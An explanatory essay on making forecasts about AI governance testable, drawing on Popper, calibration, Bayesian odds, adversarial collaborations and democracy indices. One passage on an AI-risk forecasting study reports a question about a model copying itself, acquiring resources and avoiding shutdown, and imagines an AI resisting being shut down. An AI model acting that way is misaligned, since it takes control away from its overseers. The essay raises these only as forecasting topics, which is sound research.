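# How to make forecasts about the governance of AI testable

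## What it means for a forecast about governance to be testable

The governance of AI consists of the laws, public bodies, company rules and international agreements that people use to try to steer the technology. A governance forecast is a statement, usually with a probability, about what laws, institutions or political systems will do or become. Ministers, executives, campaigners and scholars make such forecasts constantly, often without noticing, because anyone who argues for a law has some view of what will happen with it and without it. Few state that view in a form that could be proved wrong. In *Asking Better Questions*, a short paper on forecasting for technology policymakers, Dardaman and Gupta (2023) suggest that this is partly because established experts have little incentive to risk their positions on public claims that events could refute.

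### From a vague claim to a testable one

Forecasts such as "AI will outrun our institutions" are hard to test, and prominent people make similar claims. When a UN panel of 40 scientists released its preliminary report on AI in July 2026, its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said in a press release that "AI capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt" (UN, 2026). He may well be right, but someone checking the statement in 2030 would not know what to look for, because it gives no measure of adaptation, no date and no result that would count against it.

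Compare a claim about a single office. Orban (2026), in *Civilizational Metamaterials*, a theoretical paper on institutions under pressure from AI, imagines an environmental agency that used to receive 200 permit applications a year and spent about 40 analyst-hours checking each one. Consultants with AI tools now send it 2,000 a year, all of similar apparent quality, and the agency has no more analysts than before. Full checking would take 80,000 hours a year instead of 8,000, so the analysts put decisions off. Out of this story one can build a forecast:

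> The median time from a complete application to a decision at agency X will be at least twice as long in 2028 as in 2025, according to the agency's published records. Probability: 70%.

The forecast now refers to a named agency instead of "our institutions", and to a waiting time instead of "outrun". It also has two years to compare, a threshold, a source for the figures and a probability. A bad result for the forecaster is now easy to describe. For example, if the median wait in 2028 is one and a half times the 2025 figure, the predicted event will not have happened.

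Making the claim this precise removes any mention of AI. If the agency loses half its staff to a budget cut and waiting times double, the forecast comes true even though AI had nothing to do with it. Even if AI did cause the doubling, that would concern one agency and not institutions in general. The vague claim combined several claims of different kinds, and the testable version keeps only the simplest, that waiting times at this agency will double.

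### Events, effects and structures

An event claim is a claim that a particular thing will happen by a date. Dardaman and Gupta give an example from the forecasting site Metaculus, that the United States will restrict computing capacity before 2050. Their model case is an election, which has a fixed date, an uncertain result and officials who declare the winner. Legislation has similar advantages, since anyone can look up the day a bill became law. Testing an event claim takes one observation, which somebody has usually already recorded for other reasons.

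An effect claim is a claim that one thing will cause a change in another, for example that compulsory independent testing of AI models will reduce serious accidents. Counting accidents after the law takes effect is not enough to test this claim, because they might fall because developers had already improved their models, or rise because far more people use them. The test also needs an estimate of what would have happened without the law, which nobody can observe because a country's history can't be rerun. Dickinson (2026), in *AI explained*, a UN News summary of the panel's report, notes that more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines exist and that people rarely test whether they work. The missing comparison is probably part of the reason. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) describes a setting where researchers can make the comparison by varying the rules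 under which similar populations of AI agents cooperate, while holding the models, tasks and resources roughly constant.

A structural claim is a claim about the lasting shape of a society, such as who holds power or how well institutions work. For example, Dickinson reports a warning that without safeguards, AI could place powerful systems in the hands of very few governments and companies. To test this, a forecaster must first choose an observable measure of power, such as computing capacity. By the panel's figures, the United States has around three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers and China has around 15 percent. A forecaster could predict the two countries' combined share for 2035 and check it almost as easily as an election result. But that would only test a claim about computers, and a critic who thinks power lies with voters or armies would have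 no reason to change their mind. Structural claims also tend to cover decades and only a few societies, and many include an effect claim ("because of AI"), so they also lack a comparison with what would have happened without AI.

### What a claim rules out

A claim is falsifiable if some observable outcome would count against it. In *Science*, a lecture on his own work, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) recalled arriving at this idea in Vienna in 1919, when he noticed that admirers of the psychologists Freud and Adler found confirmation wherever they looked. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory could explain both by feelings of inferiority, which made one man need to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no behaviour that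 the theory would fail to explain. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place. Astronomers photographed them during an eclipse, and finding no shift would have counted against the theory. Popper concluded that a good theory rules out some outcomes, and that the more it rules out, the better it is.

Much talk about AI and government is closer to Adler's theories than to Einstein's, because it can fit any outcome. Someone who believes that AI is outrunning institutions can say that a parliament has fallen behind if it does nothing about AI and has panicked if it legislates in a hurry, and count either as confirmation. Dickinson concludes that whether AI strengthens or weakens democracy will largely depend on how quickly the world builds governance that keeps pace. That is sensible, but as it stands it is equally consistent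 with both outcomes. Popper called this kind of vagueness "a typical soothsayer's trick", though most people who write this way don't intend to trick anyone.

Testability comes in degrees, depending on how much a forecast rules out. "Some country will pass a law on AI by 2030" rules out almost nothing. "The US Congress will pass a law on AI by the end of 2027" rules out more, and specifying that the law will require a licence before a company releases an advanced model rules out more still. Each added detail also makes the forecast less likely to come true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Karl Popper* states the general rule that the more informative a theory is, the less probable it is. A forecaster who cares only about being right will therefore tend to make forecasts that rule out very little.

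A forecast that something will happen also needs a deadline, or it can never fail. "Nations will one day sign a binding treaty on AI" can't be proved wrong, because the treaty might always come next year. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* makes the same point with "unicorns exist", which no unsuccessful search can refute, since a unicorn might be living somewhere else.

One counterexample is logically enough to refute a universal claim, but in practice people have to accept the observation as a counterexample, and a defender of the theory can always blame a faulty measurement or an auxiliary assumption (an extra premise that connects the theory to something observable). Popper compared accepting an observation to a jury's verdict, which the jurors reach by an agreed procedure and a court may later revise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes him as insisting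 that scientists must lay down the criteria of refutation beforehand. Forecasters do this with a resolution rule, which states in writing the conditions, source and date they will use to judge a forecast right or wrong.

### Why one outcome cannot refute a probability

Most governance forecasts carry a probability, which makes Popper's criterion hard to apply to them. The 70% forecast about the permit agency is consistent with waiting times doubling or not doubling. *The Economist*'s final forecast for the 2020 US presidential election, which Dardaman and Gupta reproduce, gave Joe Biden a 97% chance and Donald Trump 3%. Biden won, but if Trump had won, the forecasters could have correctly replied that things with a 3% chance sometimes happen.

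Probabilities can be tested by looking at many forecasts together. Suppose someone gives a 70% probability to each of 100 independent events. If the probabilities are right, about 70 of the events will happen, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or roughly 4.6. The chance that 50 or fewer happen is about one in 45,000. Even that result would not strictly contradict the probabilities, so rejecting them means deciding to treat extremely improbable results as ruled out. Popper adopted a rule of this kind when he ran into the same difficulty with probability in physics.

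A short record is much weaker evidence. With ten such forecasts, five or fewer events will happen about 15% of the time even when every probability is correct. The calculation also assumes that the events are independent, which in politics they often are not. Twenty forecasts about American AI bills may all depend on one election, in which case twenty misses are closer to one large miss than to twenty separate ones.

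The series tests the forecaster's calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match the frequency with which the events happen. The Brier score, which grades each forecast by the squared gap between probability and outcome, serves a similar purpose. When two forecasters disagree, even a single outcome gives some evidence about whom to trust. If one gives an event 70% and the other 20%, its occurrence favours the first by 3.5 to 1, and its failure to occur favours the second by about 2.7 to 1. Either result justifies shifting only some trust from one to the other.

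### Three demands

A testable forecast is quantifiable, repeatable and falsifiable. It is quantifiable if it includes a number and specifies what that number measures. It is repeatable if other people can run the same test again or run it on new cases. It is falsifiable if a stated result would count against it. That result doesn't have to refute the forecast, so a forecast that gives a probability can also be falsifiable. If an event forecast at 70% doesn't happen, the miss counts against the forecast as one entry in a record.

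The permit forecast meets all three conditions. It includes a probability and a waiting time, and anyone with the agency's records can redo the calculation or apply it to another agency. The forecast counts as a miss if the wait in 2028 is less than double the wait in 2025.

Making a test repeatable takes more care when the measure involves judgement. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) presents a method for finding where a university's AI policies break down. It recommends that anyone repeating the exercise keep a frozen set of documents, the same boundaries for each scenario, the same scoring anchors and fixed rules for turning scores into outcomes. Several people should code the same documents to check whether they interpret them alike. These steps make the test repeatable, but they don't ensure that it measures the right thing. The paper treats as crucial whether high scores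 on documents predict how institutions actually respond.

A claim can be measurable and repeatable without being falsifiable. Suppose an advocate of the view that AI outruns institutions predicts that a yearly count of new AI laws worldwide "will show governments struggling to keep up". The count is measurable, and anyone can repeat it every year if the definition of an AI law is fixed. But the advocate could read a high count as governments scrambling and a low count as governments paralysed, so no result would contradict the claim. To make it falsifiable, the advocate has to commit to one reading in advance, for instance by predicting that fewer than 20 countries will pass such a law in 2028, and accept that a count of 20 or more is evidence against the view.

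### The clairvoyance test

A forecast with a number and a deadline can still be hard to test if its wording is unclear. A question passes the clairvoyance test if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues apply this test to their own work in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They asked forecasters in 1988 and 1997 which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and in 1997 also which borders would change. They could not score the 25-year forecasts until 2022, and by then some outcomes were open to dispute. They give the example of the phrase "formally declared nuclear power", which a clairvoyant might well have asked them to explain. They accepted that such disputes meant they had failed the test, and checked how much the results changed when they coded the disputed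 outcomes differently.

The Metaculus question about computing fails in the same way if one reads only its title, "Will the United States place restrictions on compute capacity before 2050?" A clairvoyant who could see every future statute would still have to ask whether "restrictions" include a state's moratorium on new data centres, a federal cap on training runs that a court suspends before it takes effect, or export controls on chips, which limit capacity abroad. Metaculus prints detailed conditions beneath its titles for this reason. This question comes much closer to passing: "On 31 December 2030, will a federal statute in force forbid private companies to train an AI model with more than 10²⁷ operations unless they hold a federal licence?"

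### Testable, accurate, important, useful

A testable forecast can still be wrong. Popper thought that some of Marx's early predictions were testable, and that events had shown them to be false.

A forecast can be testable without being worth having. According to the UN press release that carries Bengio's statement, the panel will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. This event claim has a date and needs only a probability to be complete. Anyone can check it on the panel's website, but it has almost no bearing on whether governments can cope with AI.

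Professional writers of forecasting questions screen out those that would be poor tests. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions for an AI agent that judges the quality of questions. The agent is told to mark down a question if further research cannot improve the forecast, as with a coin toss, or if the answer is almost certain. It must also mark down a question if the relevant facts may come out only after the date for settling it, which is a real danger with government statistics. Tetlock and colleagues look for questions of moderate difficulty. Naming the president of the United States 25 years ahead was too hard, and seeing that Pakistan and North Korea were more likely to spread nuclear weapons than Ireland or Iceland was too easy.

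An untestable claim may still matter a great deal. Popper did not doubt that much of what Freud and Adler said was important, and he expected that some of it might one day become part of a testable psychology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of a theory that became testable. Copernicus's sun-centred system at first yielded no prediction that could have shown it false, but later astronomers worked out how to test it. Bengio's statement about governments may be at the same early stage.

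## From a broad theory to a prediction that could fail

A theory about AI and government usually describes how one thing leads to another, without committing anyone to an observation on a particular date. A forecaster can get a testable prediction out of it in five steps:

1. State the mechanism, meaning what causes what, and through which people or organisations.
2. List the auxiliary assumptions that also have to be true before the mechanism produces anything observable.
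3. Derive an observable, something that should happen in a given place and period if the mechanism and the assumptions hold.
4. Ask what rival theories predict for the same observable.
5. Keep the observable only if the theories give it clearly different probabilities.

Comparing candidate predictions with those of rival theories eliminates many of them, because people with opposite theories often expect the same things to happen in the next few years.

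### A mechanism and its assumptions

The claim that states will answer less to their citizens as AI replaces citizens' labour is a good theory to practise on. It is part of a larger argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) that humanity could lose control of its economies, cultures and governments bit by bit, without any AI system suddenly seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections are only part of the reason governments serve people. Governments also need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, so a government that treats people badly enough risks losing revenue or having its soldiers refuse orders. If AI systems come to do most of the work, generate most of the taxable profits and run much of the surveillance and weaponry, a government could neglect its citizens with little risk to itself. Kulveit and colleagues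 compare this to rentier states, countries that live largely off oil or similar income. Governments there have less need to tax, citizens take less part in politics, and rulers can spend the money on keeping elites and the military loyal.

Several other things have to be true before this mechanism shows up in any statistics. AI has to keep improving and has to replace workers on a large scale. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. Governments have to succeed in taxing AI profits, since otherwise automation would make them poorer instead of more independent. The comparison with oil states also has to apply to established democracies, which is doubtful, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and is still one.

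The change must also come within the forecast period and affect whatever the forecaster measures. Kulveit and colleagues write that in South Korea and Taiwan, investment in education and the rule of law helped bring about democracy after two generations, so the reverse might take as long. They also expect that elections could continue but mean less, and that crime could fall and public services improve. Because the theory allows for regular elections and an efficient tax office, neither is evidence against it.

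### Three predictions, and what a defender could blame

"Democracies will on average be less free in 2035 than in 2025" is a poor prediction to draw from this theory, because people who blame polarisation for democratic decline expect the same. What sets the theory apart is the claim that citizens will lose most where governments have stopped needing them. One version concerns tax:

> Among the countries that were democracies in 2025, civil liberties will have declined more by 2035 in the ten where taxes on wages fell most as a share of government revenue than in the ten where that share fell least.

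Someone who thinks that governments respect citizens because voters can remove them would expect no such pattern. The prediction can be tested only if the wage-tax share falls substantially somewhere. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of American GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century, and if it hardly moves anywhere by 2035, the theory will remain untested. If the wage-tax share does fall and civil liberties hold up, a defender of the theory can still say that ten years was too short.

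Another prediction is that governments will give in to mass protests less often if they replace many of their police and soldiers with automated surveillance and weapons, because they will no longer depend on officers who might refuse to act. Someone who thinks protests work by winning over voters and politicians would expect little change. But the first prediction may not follow from the theory, because Kulveit and colleagues also expect such states to stop unrest before it starts. Only the strongest movements would then reach the streets, and those might win concessions more often. A forecaster therefore has to decide in advance whether to count protests or concessions. If neither falls, a defender of the theory can still say that human officers gave the orders and the machines only assisted them.

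The effect on administration might be visible sooner. Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials apply rigid laws with some discretion. If a welfare agency hands its hardship claims from officials to an AI system and keeps the same written rules, the theory suggests that it will grant fewer exceptions. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue instead, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". Exceptions should continue at about the old rate if officials stay in charge of the software. If the rate does not change, a defender of the disempowerment theory could reply that AI had not yet replaced officials because they were still overruling it, though this would concede a good deal to Farrell and Shalizi.

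Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A theory yields predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. The defender may even be right that ten years is too short.

Forecasters can reduce this problem by testing the assumptions separately. Someone who publishes the tax prediction can also forecast how far the wage-tax share will fall and state how many years the effect will take. Kulveit and colleagues propose some measures that would help, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These measures track how far AI has replaced people, and the claim about states depends on that replacement. But a rise in AI's share of GDP would not by itself show that any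 government had stopped listening to its citizens.

### Why a prediction should be likely to fail if the theory is false

The American psychologist Paul Meehl spent much of his career studying when a successful prediction supports a theory. *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (Meehl, 1967) argues that better data make a theory's test harder to pass in physics but easier in psychology. A theory in physics typically predicts a particular value, and better instruments can detect smaller deviations from it. A theory in psychology often predicts only a direction, for example that one group will score higher than another. Any two groups differ at least slightly, so a large enough study will find some difference, and its direction will match the prediction about half the time even if the theory is worthless. *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (Meehl, 1978) observes that theories in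 the "soft" areas of psychology tend to be neither refuted nor confirmed, but fade away as people lose interest.

Meehl argued that a prediction supports a theory only if it would probably have failed if the theory were false. The eclipse test of Einstein's theory met this standard because everybody before Einstein would have expected the opposite result, as Popper wrote in a passage quoted in the blog post *Heads I win, tails you lose?*

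The tax prediction above has the fault that Meehl described. Two groups of ten countries will almost certainly differ a little on civil liberties, so the prediction has about an even chance of coming true even if the theory is false. A stricter version would compare the gap between the groups with the gaps from thousands of random splits of the same twenty countries, generated by computer. If the forecaster predicts a gap larger than 90% of those, the prediction has about a 10% chance of coming true when wage taxes have nothing to do with civil liberties.

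The arithmetic comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of theory A against theory B by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the observed outcome if A is true, divided by its probability if B is true. The table starts from even odds.

| Probability under A | Probability under B | Odds of A to B if it happens | Odds of A to B if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
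| 80% | 70% | 1.14 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 |
| 40% | 10% | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 |

An outcome with a probability of 80% under A and 20% under B raises the probability of A from 50% to 80%. If those probabilities are 80% and 70%, the same outcome raises it only to 53%. If A is true, it takes about 54 independent outcomes of the weaker kind before the evidence adds up, on average, to 4 to 1 in favor of A. In the last row, the event will probably not happen even if A is true, but it would support A as strongly as in the first row because it is much less likely under B. The stricter tax prediction could be of this kind if someone who believes the theory gives it a 40% chance.

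By the same arithmetic, auxiliary assumptions weaken a test. Suppose a theory gives an outcome a 90% probability if four assumptions all hold, and its rival gives it 30%. If a forecaster is certain of the assumptions, a failure counts 7 to 1 against the theory. Now suppose each assumption has an independent 80% chance of being true, and the theory does no better than its rival when any of them is false. All four hold only 41% of the time, so the theory's overall probability for the outcome is about 55%, and a failure counts only 1.5 to 1 against it. A success is also weaker evidence, counting 1.8 to 1 in the theory's favor instead of 3 to 1. Relying on few assumptions therefore helps a lot, even when the predicted outcome is less dramatic.

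### Will organisations or automated research set the pace?

The procedure can also be tried on a current dispute. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want to ask how regulators could make testing faster, instead of assuming that the obstacle is permanent or that AI will remove it. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

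The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disagrees with that essay. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The project expects the resulting models to be so capable that most arguments about what AI can't do will be irrelevant. If so, research could move too fast for any institution that needs years to revise its rules.

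Despite their differences, the two views mostly imply the same things about the next few years. Members of both camps met at a two-day workshop in July 2025 to look for strong near-term disagreements and were surprised to find none. They described the result in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk that November. Both sides used "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Both expected it to arrive after the start of 2029, if at all, and expected AI to spread fairly gradually through the economy until then. Neither would have been very surprised if AI at the end of 2029 still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website.

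A question like "In early 2029, will people still hold most jobs?" can't test the two views against each other, since both would give "yes" a high probability. Both would also expect a tax office or a court to adopt AI slowly before strong AGI, so a correct prediction of this would be almost no evidence for one view over the other.

The clearest difference before 2030 concerns strong AGI. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon. Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, their framework will have failed or stopped being useful. That commitment is unusually clear, but the arrival of strong AGI before 2030 would be much stronger evidence than its absence. Suppose one camp gives strong AGI by the end of 2029 a 40% chance and the other gives it 5%. Its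 arrival would favour the first camp by 8 to 1, while its absence would favour the second by only about 1.6 to 1. Both camps consider absence more likely, so waiting until 2030 will probably not settle much.

Open-ended research offers an earlier test. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on long, messy ones. In their first evaluation of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation regularly with better models. The two camps could each publish a probability that, by the end of 2028, reviewers in one of these evaluations will recommend accepting at least half the papers. Anyone who expects automated research soon should give a much higher probability than someone who expects the chasm to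 last. If the camps gave 70% and 30%, either result would move a reader who started at even odds between them to 2.3 to 1 in favor of the camp whose forecast was closer. The result would be evidence about AI's research ability, but not about whether institutions could keep up.

Testing the claim about institutions requires a conditional forecast, which predicts one thing on the assumption that another happens. For example, if AI agents take over nearly all research at a leading AI company, will the number of new drugs that regulators approve each year double within five years? Kapoor and colleagues' position suggests a low probability unless governments reform drug testing, while someone who expects superintelligence to overcome such obstacles should give a higher one. However, the condition may not be met before 2030, in which case there will be no result to learn from.

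The question also suits one side better than the other. The AI Futures Project's theory is about research, so it needs extra assumptions about drug regulators before it implies anything about approvals. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from a joint project between supporters of rival theories of consciousness, describes the same difficulty. Some of those theories needed extra assumptions to yield a prediction, so their supporters were only weakly committed to the predictions, and the search for shared tests could push experiments towards peripheral matters.

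According to a comment in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, Narayanan also named an earlier test, saying he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This test comes with a deadline and a promise to reconsider, which is more than most theorists offer. But "fairly general-purpose" and "worked out of the box" would both fail the clairvoyance test, so the two camps could now easily disagree about whether such an assistant exists.

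### When opponents search for a decisive question together

Researchers have tried to find decisive short-term questions through adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work on the problem together. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, later published in the journal *Risk Analysis* (2025), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The eleven sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, who had top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

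For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their main task was to find cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's probability of catastrophe. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts and developed four for longer study. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened.

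The two groups' beliefs barely converged. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their figures cited the response of policymakers and the public to AI risk that spring, so some of the movement had little to do with the debate. Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

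One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic said such a finding would raise the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, but gave the finding only a 1% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average (roughly 5%).

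They offer several reasons why no question did better. The years to 2030 may contain too little information about the rest of the century. Probability theory also limits how much a sceptic can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, give more than a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or above, because their current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. The two sides may also imagine different events behind the same answer. If they were told that an AI had resisted being shut down, a concerned participant might picture a system defying governments, and a sceptic a harmless incident that met the wording. Better questions may also exist. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find them another way, by asking experts to build simplified networks of linked forecasting questions.

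The study had 22 participants and covered one topic, so it can't rule out the existence of decisive short-term questions. Collaborations in other fields seem to change more minds, though this is based on participants' own accounts. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% that the answer was complicated.

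The study's most instructive question for governance failed as a test of the two groups' views on catastrophe. Participants estimated the probability that the government would require testing of AI models before deployment by 2030. The median concerned participant gave this 80% and the median sceptic 10%, a larger gap than on almost any other question. The question is excellent for comparing forecasters, since a testing law would favour the concerned group's forecast by 8 to 1. But neither group's view of catastrophe depended on the law. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe was 21% with or without it, and the sceptics' was 0.1% either way. When two groups give an event very different probabilities, a forecaster still has to check that the difference comes from the theories being tested.

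## Choosing a measure of governance

The forecaster in the previous section who predicted a decline in civil liberties still has to choose whose figures will settle the forecast, and that choice can decide the result. In spring 2026, the publishers of two widely used measures of democracy reported on 2025. The Economist Intelligence Unit's *Democracy Index 2025* (EIU, 2026) was subtitled "Democracy stabilises after eight years of decline". *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reported that democracy for the average person in the world had fallen back to its 1978 level. A forecast of further decline could have been judged right or wrong depending on which report was used.

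### Four kinds of measure

Counting laws is easy, and anyone can check the result because legislatures publish what they pass. But a simple count gives the same weight to a short ban on fake nude images as to the European Union's AI Act, and it covers only what governments have written down. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues give an example from constitutional law in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. Rafael Correa eliminated presidential term limits in Ecuador to seek a third term. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan adopted them in Turkey as he centralised power, so someone counting legal limits on leaders would have recorded progress there.

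Counts of enforcement actions, such as fines, inspections and orders to withdraw a product, come closer to measuring what governments do, but it is hard to know whether a high count is good or bad. A regulator that issues few fines may be dealing with well-behaved companies or may have no staff. EIU reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which polices attempts by the president to hollow out programmes without Congress, has opened 39 investigations into possible violations of the law. That could be evidence that oversight works or that lawbreaking is widespread.

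For an expert-coded index, specialists answer set questions about a country and researchers combine the answers into a score. The index can therefore cover things that nobody counts, such as how much journalists censor themselves. According to the Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025), relying on judgement brings more risk of bias, but more objective measures may miss the aspects of erosion that are hard to measure. The guide also describes event data, which are records of single incidents. They give a detailed picture of one country but are hard to add up for comparisons between countries.

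Researchers score the conduct of AI companies by listing what a responsible company should do, reading what each company has published and awarding points. Because outsiders rarely see inside these companies, such scores are often the only systematic evidence of their conduct, but they depend on what the companies choose to disclose.

### Validity and agreement

A measure is valid if it tracks what the forecast is about. Coders agree if they give the same case the same score when following the same instructions. A measure can have either quality without the other. For example, Knutsen and colleagues imagine a rule that counts a country as democratic if its name contains the word "democratic". Coders would agree on every case, but the rule would count the Democratic People's Republic of Korea as democratic.

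Coders also disagree more often than one might expect about facts that look simple. Knutsen and colleagues cite a database of elections whose coders record, for example, whether an opposition party boycotted the vote. Two coders gave the same answer in 83% of cases on average, and in as few as 58% for some questions.

Raw percentages can flatter the coders, too. Suppose two people check 100 AI laws for a licensing requirement, and each marks five of them "yes" at random. They will still agree on about 90 laws, because both mark nearly everything "no". A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

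κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two coders agree on 92 of the 100 laws, kappa is only about 0.16, where 0 means no better than luck and 1 means perfect agreement.

A forecaster can check whether a measure distinguishes what it is meant to capture from closely related things, although no formula settles whether it is valid. *AI-Amplified Democratic Backsliding* presents a pilot index of how far AI might worsen democratic decline in different countries. Denmark scores best (86.2) and China worst (28.6), and the top ten are all liberal democracies. An ordinary democracy index would produce much the same ranking, so anyone using the new scores to forecast the effects of AI needs some evidence that the scores measure more than how democratic a country already is.

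### How many large economies will be authoritarian in 2040?

A recent set of forecasts shows how much can depend on these choices. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey, known as LEAP, in which 339 experts make monthly forecasts about AI and its effects. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. One question in the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked how many of the world's ten largest economies EIU will class as authoritarian by 2040.

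The answer today is two, China and Russia. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number to be roughly the same in 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, the median expert gave about a 25% chance to four or more and a 5% chance to five or more. Those who expected higher numbers argued that rapid progress would strengthen tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

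EIU scores 167 countries and territories from 0 to 10. The scores come from 60 questions with two or three permitted answers each, according to Wikipedia's *Democracy Index*. EIU's *Democracy Index 2023* (2024) groups the questions into five categories: how open and competitive elections are, how well the government works, how far citizens take part in politics, political culture, and civil liberties. EIU scores each category out of ten and averages the five. It classes countries above 8 as full democracies, those between 6 and 8 as flawed democracies, those between 4 and 6 as hybrid regimes, and those below 4 as authoritarian regimes.

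The average category has twelve questions, so if one answer drops from the best option to the middle one, the country's overall score falls by about 0.08 (half a point out of twelve, times ten, divided by five). A change that small can move a country near a cut-off into a different regime type. Romania moved from hybrid regime to flawed democracy in 2025 when its score rose from 5.99 to 6.11, a gain that one or two changed answers can produce. EIU attributes the rise to strong turnout at two elections.

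None of the eight democracies on LEAP's list is near 4.0. India has the lowest score of the eight at 6.96, and the United States has 7.65. To reach 4.0, India would have to go from the best answer to the worst on about 18 of the 60 questions. India lost 0.33 points in 2025 and would reach 4.0 in about nine years at that rate. The United States lost 0.2 and would take about 18 years, missing the 2040 deadline. However, one year's change is a poor basis for predicting the next fifteen. On a question listed beside Metaculus' *What fraction of the world's population will live in a democracy* (2021), 55 forecasters predicted that the American score would be 7.08 in 2040.

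A small coding change would therefore not change today's count, but it could easily change the count in 2040 if one of the eight had fallen to 4.05 by then. Descriptions of the index also differ on how to classify a score of exactly 4.00. An older version of the Wikipedia article puts it in the authoritarian band, while the Indian think tank SPRF puts it in the hybrid band.

The list of ten economies causes a bigger problem. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the 25% both as the chance that two of today's eight democracies will become authoritarian and as the chance that the number of authoritarian countries in the top ten will reach four. These are the same only if the same ten countries stay on the list and China and Russia stay authoritarian. Russia, Canada and Brazil have economies of similar size in dollars. If Brazil replaced Russia in the top ten, the number of authoritarian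 countries on the list would drop to one even if no country's political system changed.

Switching to a different index changes the count more. For Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, more than 4,200 experts rate specific features of their countries' politics, such as the independence of the courts. V-Dem's researchers combine the ratings into several indices, including a Liberal Democracy Index from 0 to 1, and sort countries into two kinds of democracy and two kinds of autocracy. Nord and colleagues count India as an autocracy and, most recently, Indonesia too, though they place Indonesia in a grey zone near the line between democracy and autocracy. The table gives today's count under two indices and two ways of ranking economies. In the ranking by purchasing power, which adjusts for local prices, Indonesia and Brazil replace Italy and Canada.

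| Ranking of economies | Authoritarian on the Democracy Index | Autocracies according to V-Dem |
|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates | 2 (China, Russia) | 3 (China, Russia, India) |
| Purchasing power | 2 (China, Russia) | 4 (China, Russia, India, Indonesia) |

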